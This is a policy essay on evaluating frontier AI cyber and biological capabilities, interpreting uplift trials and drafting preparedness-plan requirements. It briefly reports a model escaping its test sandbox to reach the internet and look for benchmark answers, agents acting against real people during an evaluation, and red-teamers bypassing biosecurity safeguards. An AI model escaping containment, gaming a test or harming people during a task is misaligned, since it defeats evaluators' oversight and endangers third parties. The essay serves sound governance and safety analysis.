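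The best measure of a model's success depends on whether the attacker can retry safely. Someone looking for a flaw in downloaded software can run the model a thousand times without anyone noticing the failures, so the right measure is the chance of at least one success. Someone attacking a monitored company network may get caught on the first failure, so the success rate per attempt is more relevant.

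Small samples are another problem. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time will still fail ten times in a row about 6 percent of the time (0.75 to the tenth power), so ten failures don't show that a model can't do a task. Mythos Preview's three successes and GPT-5.5's two on The Last Ones are also too close to show which model is better at hacking. The result on Zero Energy was much clearer. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts on that range. A model with a true success rate of 78 percent would have only about a 5 percent chance of doing that, so Astra's true rate is probably higher than 78 percent.

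### From a score to a decision

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and reported a "striking leap" on many benchmarks in its *System Card* (2026). The company was especially worried by the model's ability to build exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then combine those into a complete attack. Anthropic held back a general release and gave access to a few major technology companies through Project Glasswing (described in IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*) so that defenders could repair important software first.

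Anthropic's preparedness plan did not require any of this, and the company could have released the model to everyone without breaking the plan. Its decision was a judgment call, and probably a good one, but no outsider could have predicted it from the plan or held Anthropic to it.

Anthropic based its concern about Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities largely on how the model performed when it searched real software for new flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) relays critics' argument that Anthropic was exaggerating, based on GPT-5.5 being on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. AISI's figures support the critics on puzzles and The Last Ones, but similar puzzle scores can't show whether the two models are equally good at finding new flaws in real software. Developers can reach opposite decisions from similar benchmark scores when the benchmarks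 don't measure the ability in dispute.

OpenAI's thresholds made its decision easier to follow. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, the level below Critical. After early tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical, and it later confirmed that the model had reached that level. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating at launch in November. Constantin reports that AISI said its results supported both ratings.

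That conclusion seems right, though it rests on only part of OpenAI's definition. Zero Energy is good evidence that the models can attack a hardened target with no planned route in, but it is a single simulated network, so it can't establish that they can find serious flaws in "many" real systems. Irregular's results are more relevant to that second ability, but a 30 percent success rate on medium challenges is open to interpretation. OpenAI's definition requires only one of the two abilities, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the second. A threshold that required both would have been much easier for a developer to dispute.

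### What Moonshot's training change achieved

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published the weights in November. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its refusals, so Moonshot tried to reduce the hacking ability itself. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this ability to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its later training. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

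To measure the effect, Moonshot used an internal test built from recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The model gets the program, its source code and a short hint, and passes if it makes the program run code of the model's choosing. Moonshot counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. The released version solved 81 percent of tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained without the removals and 33.3 percent for its predecessor, K3. Moonshot measured 85.7 percent for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

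The comparison between the two versions is unusually useful, and more developers should publish one. But the reduction was small compared with the gain from 33.3 percent, and it may be smaller still for an attacker who keeps trying. If every task were equally hard, success rates of 90.5 and 81 percent within three attempts would imply rates of about 54 and 43 percent per attempt. After ten attempts, both versions would solve more than 99 percent of tasks, and the benefit of the removal would nearly disappear. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so some gap would probably remain, but Moonshot could easily have tested this by allowing more attempts.

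Moonshot's main defense was that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, so it would not extend what attackers could already do. AISI has since tested the released model and published the results in December as *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5, from the previous June, on three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. Neither model completed the hardest range. These results are roughly consistent with Moonshot's claim about timing.

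*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives a cost of about 42 dollars per successful run and says that the simplest range had antivirus software on every machine. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks. Even after Moonshot's cut of 9.5 points, the model can therefore attack partly defended networks cheaply, and nobody can recall it. In August, Moonshot's Chinese competitor Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A delay gives defenders a little time but does not reduce the model's ability to attack networks.

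### How evaluations go wrong

The most common problem in 2026 is saturation, where models score so well on a test that it can no longer distinguish them. GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 73.5 percent in CAISI's evaluation on Cybench, a well-known set of capture-the-flag puzzles. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was solving all of them. ExploitBench saturated even faster. The best US models averaged about 76 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent in September. The head of AISI said the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer".

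In an evaluation report, saturation appears as a row of scores above 90 percent, with little difference between old and new models. Such scores show only a minimum level of ability, not how far the model exceeds it, though a developer may present them as thorough testing.

Undefended targets make models look more dangerous than they are. The Last Ones has no human defenders or defensive software, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones. A developer's report should be equally specific. If it says a model "can compromise enterprise networks" without describing the defenses, readers should assume there were none.

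Refusals can completely hide a model's ability. Booz Allen gave one model a task that it declined on the grounds that it had no credentials, but a version of the model tuned for cyber work completed the same task. Refusals also make scores hard to interpret. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, refuses 40, succeeds in 30 and fails in 30. Its score is 30 percent if refusals count as failures and 50 percent if testers leave them out. Neither figure is a good estimate of what the model could do with the refusals removed, because it may have refused the tasks it was best at. A low score is a warning sign when the report includes no count of refusals and no statement that the safeguards were off.

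Weak elicitation is harder to spot, because a low score can come from either a poor test or a weak model. Possible signs include a small token budget, a single attempt, or a scaffold that the developer hasn't updated since its last model. Results for an early version may also understate the capabilities of the model that customers eventually get. Mythos Preview, for example, went from three successes to six on The Last Ones between April and May.

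Some models have also left their test environments. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) reports that during a test in Britain in August 2026, Kimi K3 used a configuration flaw to escape its sealed environment and reach the internet. Constantin reports that it was looking for the benchmark's answers. Escapes like this invalidate the score, since a model that copies an answer hasn't demonstrated the skill being tested, but they also reveal a skill that the testers hadn't meant to measure.

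In a worse incident at AISI, agents took sustained action against real people in a small number of runs of a cyber evaluation. AISI had given them internet access because a real attacker would have it. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring runs live and reconsidered its test design. It resumed most of its work around the start of October.

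These precautions make the tests less realistic. AISI kept K3.1 Pro off the internet in its later tests, so the model could not look up documentation or download tools as an attacker's model could. The restriction is justified because it keeps the model from attacking strangers' systems, but a report should mention it because it may lower the score. A law that requires strong elicitation should also require secure test environments, or it will oblige companies to run dangerous experiments without adequate containment.

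### Measures that suit a legal requirement

A statute can describe the properties a test must have and leave the choice of tests to developers and a regulator, who can replace them as models improve. It should not name specific tests or set pass marks, because tests can become outdated within months. Zero Energy was useful as a test for less time than it took to build, and The Last Ones went from unsolved in April to solved by an open-weight model in July.

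The most useful rule would require a developer that says its model is below a cyber threshold to cite a relevant test that the model failed with safeguards off, a good scaffold and a budget that a serious attacker could afford. High scores on saturated puzzles can't support such a claim, and neither can failures after one attempt. If the model has passed every relevant test the developer has, the developer doesn't know how capable it is and should treat it as having crossed the threshold until a harder test exists. This would give companies a reason to build harder tests.

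Some of the tests should use real software with no planted flaw, and at least one should use a defended network. Tests on real software stay useful because programs change and new flaws replace those that get fixed. Ranges need more upkeep, but they are the only tests described here that cover a whole intrusion. A government can also withhold some tasks from developers so that no model is trained on them, as may happen with the classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409.

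For cyber ranges, the law should require developers to report both the number of complete successes and the average number of steps completed. The average gives earlier warning. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of 32 steps on The Last Ones before Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. Google's early-warning level for cyberattacks is a sensible use of this evidence. Complete successes are better for the threshold itself, since an attacker who gets halfway through a network may have achieved very little.

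Cost per success is also worth requiring because it combines attempts and budget in a figure that a non-specialist can understand. If an attempt costs 50 dollars and one in ten succeeds, each success costs 500 dollars on average. A regulator can compare that with what a criminal would pay a skilled person for the same work. The figure falls whenever computing gets cheaper, even if the model doesn't change, so a developer should have to recalculate it periodically for as long as the model is available.

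## How biological capability is evaluated

Nobody can lawfully make a biological weapon to check a model's advice, so evaluators test something harmless and infer from the result how dangerous the model is. Some kinds of test require far more assumptions than others to support that inference, and a regulator who reads only the score will not see how much was assumed.

### Questions written by experts

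The least expensive tests are sets of questions that specialists write and other specialists check. Some require only textbook knowledge, while others test tacit knowledge, the know-how that scientists pick up at the bench and seldom write down. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a model assessed under Meta's preparedness plan, describes tests of knowledge and of experimental design. Some of these tests are private and use harmful work or deliberate substitutes for it. The report acknowledges that the suite does not cover every ability that could help an attacker.

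A high score points to real danger only if knowledge is what attackers lack, and if they would think to ask the right questions and could put the answers into practice. As in cyber, a low score could once help rule out danger, but current models rarely fail basic questions. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study for the research organization RAND, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many tasks in biology benchmarks are no longer informative. Models' recent gains are mostly in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real-world risk.

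An average score can hide those gains. Suppose a test has 80 easy questions that every model answers correctly and 20 hard ones. An old model gets four of the hard questions right and a new one gets 12. The overall score rises from 84 to 92 percent, which looks like slow progress, but the score on the hard questions triples. Developers should report the score on the hard questions separately.

Harder questions will help only for a while. The biosecurity organization SecureBio points out in *When AI outgrows our best scientists* that experts can't supply the correct answers once models outperform them. It suggests testing models on tasks too difficult for human experts. Evaluators would then have to check the answers another way, such as with a harmless experiment, which would be much slower and more expensive.

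### Troubleshooting scored against specialists

In a troubleshooting test, the model reads about an experiment that went wrong and has to work out why. Testers can give the same problems to working scientists and compare their scores with the model's. These tests come closer than factual questions to measuring what an attacker would need, because laboratory work often fails for reasons that no textbook covers.

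Models already do well on tests of biological capability. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes OpenAI's August 2025 tests of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. On tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and the top models came within five points of the estimated score of human experts.

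This result raises more concern about trained users than about novices. The specialists who write the problems know which details matter and describe them in technical language. A beginner may only be able to tell the model that the sample looks cloudy, and may not recognize a wrong answer. A developer who bases a claim about novices on a troubleshooting score has to assume that novices can describe their own failures about as well as an expert would.

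### Agents with design tasks

An AI agent is a model that can use software and work through a task in many steps. In biology, testers often give agents access to programs that analyze or design biological molecules. People usually need training to operate these programs, so an agent that can run them might replace a skilled collaborator.

In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a study for RAND, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that agents could handle the initial interactions with biological programs, which could reduce the expertise a user needs. The researchers call for targeted tests of whether agents can also do design work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is concerned about longer chains of work, in which agents may increasingly coordinate several programs across planning, laboratory automation and repeated improvement of a design (*Frontier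 AI Agents and Biological Tools*, 2026).

Testers can score many of these tasks by computer, which makes them quick to repeat for each new model. But a design that scores well in a prediction program may not work in a laboratory, and someone would still have to make it. The result also depends on how much of the work the testers did. An agent that finishes a design using software a scientist chose has shown much less than one that chose the software itself. Paskov, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents*, call such evaluations promising but sensitive to interpretation, because testers often leave such choices about the test unstated or poorly documented. A developer's report should therefore list the tools the agent was given and any human help it received.

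### Expert red-teaming

Red-teaming means asking people to attack a system to find its weaknesses. In biology, specialists question the model over hours or days and judge whether its answers would help someone cause harm. They can follow up on a surprising answer, which isn't possible with a fixed set of questions.

Red-teaming has no comparison group, however, so it is better at finding a problem than at measuring its size. A specialist may judge an answer dangerous without knowing whether a novice could have found the same information with a search engine, or could use it. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, note that red-teaming often lacks the structure needed to estimate cause and effect reliably.

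Red teams also test safeguards, and readers can easily confuse those results with measurements of capability. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory reports in *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) that it got past the biological safeguards of many leading models, with a 100 percent success rate against ten of 14 on one set of requests. This is strong evidence against relying on refusals alone, but much weaker evidence about capability, because a model that answers a forbidden request may answer it badly.

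### A trial with 153 novices

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign some participants to use AI and others to work without it, then compare what the two groups achieve. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a large difference in results probably comes from the AI. The word "uplift" implies that AI helps, which the evidence doesn't always support, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the term as a main label.

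*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) was the largest public trial of this kind in a physical biology laboratory when it was published in February 2026. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that would normally block some biology questions.

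Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025. They were given five harmless tasks and told only the goal of each. They had to work out the method and pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. Three of the tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) formed a core set that stood in for making a virus. Before the trial began, the researchers registered completion of all three as their main measure.

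Four people with AI completed the core set, compared with five without it:

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Ratio of the rates (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
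| Producing a harmless virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the interval for the core set is wide enough to be compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

The secondary results suggest a modest benefit from AI. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7 percent of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5 percent of the others, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). This result deserves some caution because the researchers tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests. Even if AI had no effect, five independent tests would have about a 23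 percent chance of producing at least one P-value below the usual 0.05 cutoff.

Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps and found that more of the AI group than the comparison group completed 21 of them. These 21 results largely count the same people repeatedly, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones. The researchers later fitted a statistical model to all five tasks combined and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task 1.42-fold, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 percent probability of any benefit. A small benefit is therefore more likely than none, but the trial doesn't establish it.

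Participants' behavior and ratings help explain the weak effect. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos demonstrate careful handling. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. In the DNA task, participants with AI placed their first orders sooner but were no more likely to order the right materials, because the models often recommended the wrong ones. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to see it as somewhat less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

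The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, which is a reason to look closely at the design. But the researchers registered the main measure in advance, and they say the funders had no authority over the design.

### Why the trial could have missed a doubling

A trial that finds "no significant difference" may have missed a real one. Suppose that 5 percent of novices would complete a set of tasks without AI and 10 percent would complete it with AI, and that a trial puts 76 people in each group. On average, about four people would succeed without AI and about eight with it, a gap that chance alone often produces.

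The standard error, which measures the typical size of chance variation in the difference, is:

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 76 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 76) ≈ 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points

The true difference of 5 points is only about 1.2 standard errors. A one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit, usually requires an observed difference of about 1.64 standard errors. The trial would therefore detect the doubling only about a third of the time. Detecting it 80 percent of the time would require roughly 340 people in each group.

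The actual trial had the same problem. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it, but the tasks proved much harder than expected. They calculate that their trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core set, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. In the earlier example of 1,000 would-be attackers, a doubling added 10,000 expected deaths a year. A developer that cites an uplift trial as evidence of safety should have to state the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect. If that effect is larger than the one described in the developer's threshold, the trial can't show that the model is below the threshold.

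*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), about a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that uplift studies should give up on statistical power and aim for a rich description of how AI changes people's work, partly because nobody currently uses these studies to make a simple yes-or-no decision. But a preparedness plan with a threshold requires that kind of decision, so regulators need numbers as well. The description is still useful because evaluators can use findings such as the models' bad advice about DNA materials to decide what to check first in the next model.

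### Other problems with uplift trials

Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies in biology, cybersecurity and other fields. Two of the paper's co-authors had also worked on the novice trial. The studies the interviewees discussed had a median of 110 participants, and three were never expected to be published, for commercial or security reasons.

Several interviewees worried that trials have to be narrow. An attacker can choose among many routes, but researchers usually have the resources to test only one, and finding no uplift on that route doesn't rule out uplift on the others. Researchers also use students as stand-ins for attackers, and the students may be less determined and less skilled at using AI. One interviewee expected a complete beginner to get little from AI at first but to do much better after six months of learning to use it, which is far more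 practice than a four-hour course provides.

Unlike the drug in a medical trial, the model being tested can also change during a study, because companies update their models without warning. One interviewee had seen a model begin to refuse more requests. In the novice trial, participants received GPT-5 on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the trial ended, so the result reflects a changing mix of models. Researchers can avoid this if the developer guarantees a fixed version for the length of the study. A law could reasonably require that guarantee when a developer intends to rely on the results.

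People in the comparison group may secretly use AI, which makes the measured effect too small. Four of the 76 people in the novice trial's internet group admitted to using AI, though excluding them did not change the conclusions. Interviewees suggested monitoring, blocked networks, and an amnesty after the study so that participants can admit to cheating without losing their pay.

The choice of comparison is harder to fix because it depends on what the trial is for. If the comparison group uses last year's AI, each new model may appear to add little. For example, if four successive models each raise the success rate by 20 percent over the one before, each comparison shows only a 20 percent increase, but the rate more than doubles overall (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem. A comparison group with no AI avoids it, and developers should include one even as people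 who don't use AI become less typical of the public.

Paskov, Wei and colleagues conclude that policy should rest on several studies with different designs. This is good advice but difficult to follow before a release. The novice trial began in June 2025 and its results appeared in February 2026, after the companies had replaced the models it used. Developers will mostly have to rely on question sets and agent tasks, and use occasional trials to learn how well those faster tests predict what people can do.

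### Later models and trained users

The novice trial is decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers. It can't support the same conclusion about the models of late 2026, which are much more capable. This is partly because participants had to succeed at every task to finish the core set, so weakness on a single task could keep the overall result low.

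Suppose that a person using AI has a 70 percent chance of completing one task, 15 percent for a second and 20 percent for a third, and that the three are independent. The chance of completing all three is 0.70 × 0.15 × 0.20, or 2.1 percent. If a new model stops giving bad advice on the second task and the success rate on it rises to 60 percent, the overall chance quadruples to 8.4 percent. The DNA task may have been a weak point of this kind, and Hong and colleagues note that newer systems specialized for biology make significantly fewer errors in such work.

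The trial also can't show how much AI helps trained people. They may get more out of a model than novices do because they can recognize wrong answers and ask better questions, but they already know much of the information it could provide. A developer whose threshold covers trained users needs a separate trial with them, or at least red-teaming by people with similar skills.

Zhang argues that before testing, developers should specify the kind of attacker they are modeling, using six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time. This would make results much easier to compare. For example, a test with undergraduates in a well-equipped laboratory models an attacker with little knowledge but good infrastructure, whereas most lone attackers would lack both knowledge and infrastructure.

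The trial also bears on an older dispute about whether AI increases biological risk. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the available scientific evidence did not support popular concerns about this risk. It called for research on the whole chain from a model to a harmful release, including access to materials, skills and facilities. However, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons.

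The trial counts against the stronger reading of Brent and McKelvey's claim as it applies to novices, since people with access to capable models usually failed at much simpler work. But the sceptics' case from 2024 is also weaker now, because it depended on the models and the few studies available then. They are still right to demand analysis of the whole chain of steps. Hong's team supplied the laboratory and the materials, so the trial could not measure whether AI helps someone obtain them. If obtaining them is the main obstacle, even a large benefit from AI in laboratory work would add little risk.

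### Thresholds when tests can't rule danger out

Biological tests are better at detecting danger than at ruling it out. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That month, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. It warned that ruling out that a model had reached the company's next capability threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible under the current regime".

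A developer unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold can wait for proof that the model is dangerous, or treat the threshold as crossed until it has good evidence otherwise. Anthropic took the second, more cautious approach with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), it treated that model as reaching the lower of its two thresholds, which covers non-novel chemical and biological weapons. In November 2026, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel ones.

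OpenAI and Google draw their lines differently. OpenAI's thresholds below come from version 2 of its Preparedness Framework (April 2025), and Google's from its Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025):

| Developer | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Help with novel ones |
| OpenAI | Meaningful help for novices to create known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carrying out the whole process without human intervention |
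| Google | Help for attackers with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale, in set scenarios | No separate level |

OpenAI's lower threshold is the easiest to test because it specifies a type of user and a fixed comparison. An uplift trial with novices can address it directly, and the internet group in the novice trial is fairly close to people with the tools of 2021. The fixed date also prevents a series of small increases in capability from going unnoticed because each model is compared only with the last. Google's wording is closer to what a government cares about, because expected harm depends on both how likely an attack is and how many people it would hurt. But nobody can measure expected harm in a laboratory, so Google has to estimate it from assumptions about attackers, and an outsider can't check the conclusion without seeing those assumptions. None of the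 three companies attaches a number to its threshold.

The higher thresholds are harder to evaluate because no trial can safely test whether a model helps an expert create a new biological threat, and there are no past cases to compare with. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews new models in detail, agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed Anthropic's higher threshold, but he doubted that tests for such thresholds would detect a sudden jump in capability in advance.

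That doubt seems justified. Tests usually measure skills separately, but as the arithmetic of the three tasks shows, overall ability can jump when a model improves at the one skill that was holding it back. A developer that tracks only average scores might see steady progress until the jump. In August 2026, the researcher who led a RAND report on AI and bioweapons said that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). The same researcher described progress in AI biology as very fast, so this may not remain true for long.

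Developers can prepare for a sudden jump in capability by acting before a model crosses the threshold. They can identify the skills the model still lacks for the most dangerous work, test those skills with harmless tasks, and strengthen safeguards when the model starts to succeed at the last few. This would sometimes restrict a model that turns out to be harmless, which would hinder medical researchers. Giving those researchers vetted access would reduce the problem, whereas missing a jump in biological capability could lead to damage that no later safeguard would undo.

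## What a preparedness plan should be required to contain

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act require large developers to publish a preparedness plan covering ten topics, and the two lists are almost identical. In California the plan must describe how the developer "approaches" each topic. Under the New York State Senate text, it must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. The New York wording is better, because a developer in California could describe its approach to outside testing by writing that it doesn't use any. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection seems to have read SB 53 that way, since its analysis describes developers explaining "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk.

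The EU's requirements are more detailed. They come from the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code of Practice that independent experts drafted for the most advanced models. Developers that sign the Code give their unredacted plan to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. They publish only a summary, and only when it is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

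| Part of the plan | California and New York | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenarios | Not mentioned | Scenarios for each identified risk, with estimates of likelihood and severity |
| Capability thresholds | How the developer defines and assesses them | Measurable tiers, at least one above the model's present level, with a safety margin |
| Timing of tests | Review before release or extensive internal use | Quick tests at chosen trigger points, full assessment before release |
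| Safeguards | How the developer applies them | What each tier calls for; no going ahead while the risk is unacceptable |
| Protection of the weights | Practices for securing unreleased weights | A stated set of attackers that the security must withstand |
| Internal use | How the developer manages the risk; regular summaries to the state | Same test of acceptable risk as for release |
| Who decides | Internal governance practices | Separate responsibilities for owning, monitoring, overseeing and checking risk |
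| Incidents | How the developer identifies and responds to them | Tracking, investigation and reports within 2 to 15 days |
| Revision | Yearly review; changes public within 30 days | Review at least yearly; a log of what changed and why |
| Departures | A duty to comply and not to mislead | A record of departures and reasons, with plans to prevent more |

### Scenarios and thresholds

Neither state law mentions threat scenarios, though a threshold makes little sense without one. A drafter can fix this with one sentence requiring developers to name the attacker, the target and the harm that each threshold represents.

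The Code requires at least one tier above the model's present level, so a developer whose model reaches its highest tier has to write a new one. OpenAI signed the Code in 2025 and has since rated two models at Critical, the top cyber level in its April 2025 plan, so it needs a further tier unless it has already added one. The safety margin has to allow for weak elicitation, later improvements in the model and attackers who get around the safeguards. For instance, a developer that thinks the real danger begins when a model completes all 32 steps of a simulated intrusion might act when it completes 20.

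None of the three texts requires a developer to put a number on the most risk it will accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) calls this number a risk tolerance and recommends that developers express it as a probability and a severity. It also recommends that they pair each danger threshold with a target for how well the safeguards must work.

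Suppose a developer will accept adding at most a 0.1 percent yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack, and it estimates that its new model would add 2 percent without safeguards. The safeguards must then remove at least 95 percent of the added risk, because 0.1 is 5 percent of 2. The 2 percent would be a rough guess, and developers will be reluctant to publish it. But they already make such a guess, at least implicitly, whenever they call a set of safeguards adequate, and outsiders can challenge it only if they can see it.

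### Timing, safeguards and the weights

Under the state laws, the developer reviews its assessments when it decides to release a model or to use it extensively inside the company. By then the model exists and can be stolen. SB 1047 would have required safety protocols and cybersecurity protections before training began, but SB 53 left out that requirement, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* recounts. Signatories to the Code run quick tests earlier, at points they choose during development, such as when training reaches a certain amount of computation. A law could require such testing points and let developers set them.

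The state laws require developers only to describe how they apply safeguards. New York's original act would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Cooley reports that the amended law removed the ban. Signatories to the Code may not go ahead while the risk is unacceptable. They must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards, and assess it again. However, each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the rule is only as strict as those criteria.

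The Code is most concrete about protecting the weights. Every signatory must state which attackers its security is meant to stop, including insiders and an outside team comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to 1 million euros and no existing access to the company. A security firm could test a developer against that description. This standard is probably too low for the most capable models, because a foreign intelligence agency can spend far more, and the Code lets each signatory decide whether to expect such an attacker.

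### Internal use and the people who decide

Besides covering internal use in the plan, developers must send the state a confidential summary of their internal-use assessments every three months. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the Office of Emergency Services, whereas in New York the regulator has to agree to the change. New York's version is safer because a developer under commercial pressure could otherwise schedule its next summary well after a risky project.

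The Code applies the same standard of acceptable risk to developing, using and releasing a model. This is sensible for automated AI research, where the developer may be the main user.

On who makes decisions, SB 53 requires "internal governance practices", which could mean almost anything. A signatory can satisfy the Code by having a board committee oversee risk, the heads of research or product own it, and a senior executive responsible for neither research nor product monitor it. Under this arrangement, someone else, supported by internal auditors, reports to the board on whether the system works. A state law could at least require the independent executive. It should also require the plan to name the person who can stop a release, because otherwise everyone can assume that somebody else would have objected.

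### Incidents, revisions and departures

The state laws have a serious gap on stolen weights. AGORA's copy of SB 53 counts theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", and New York adopted the same definition. If a foreign agency stole a frontier model and nobody had yet been hurt, this provision would not require the developer to tell either state. Signatories to the Code must report such a theft within five days. New York's general deadline of 72 hours is far better than California's 15 days, but it doesn't apply to thefts that fall outside the definition.

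A drafter should also consider when a weakened plan takes effect. Both state laws give a developer 30 days after a material change to publish the new text and its reasons. A developer could therefore drop a safeguard on the first of the month, release a model the next day, and disclose the change at the end of the month, too late for the public to object. A better rule would let developers strengthen a plan at once but weaken it only 30 days after publishing the change, unless the regulator approves an emergency exception.

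Departures from a plan are harder to see than changes to it. SB 53 requires developers to comply with their plans and bars materially false statements about compliance, except for reasonable statements made in good faith, but it doesn't require a developer to announce that it broke a commitment. Signatories to the Code must record each departure and the reason for it when they review their plan, but they don't have to publish that review. Requiring a short public notice of every departure would be better than either approach, and it would add no work for a company that follows its plan.

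### Two versions of one commitment

Here is a cyber commitment that a developer could hardly ever breach:

> We will regularly test our frontier models for advanced cyber capabilities. If a model could significantly assist severe cyberattacks, we will apply appropriate safeguards before wide release and may consider pausing deployment.

This version covers the same ground in a form an outsider could check:

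> We will test each model before anyone outside the company uses it, and again whenever the computation used to train it has doubled. We will turn off the model's refusals and filters and give it ten attempts on each of ten simulated company networks with active defenses, spending up to $1,000 on computing per attempt. Our outside evaluator will choose the networks. If the model takes full control of any network in any attempt, or if we do not finish the tests, we will treat it as having crossed the threshold and limit it to customers whose identity and security work we have verified. We will not release it more widely until the evaluator has tried to get 50 harmful requests past our filters and succeeded with at most one. The chief risk officer must approve that release in writing. We will publish the decision, and any departure from this commitment, within five working days.

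A company could test once a year, after three new models have gone on sale, and still claim to test "regularly", so the second version ties testing to two events that leave dated records. A company could also use a quiz to test for "advanced cyber capabilities", so the second version specifies the targets, the budget and the number of attempts, and does not let the company choose the networks.

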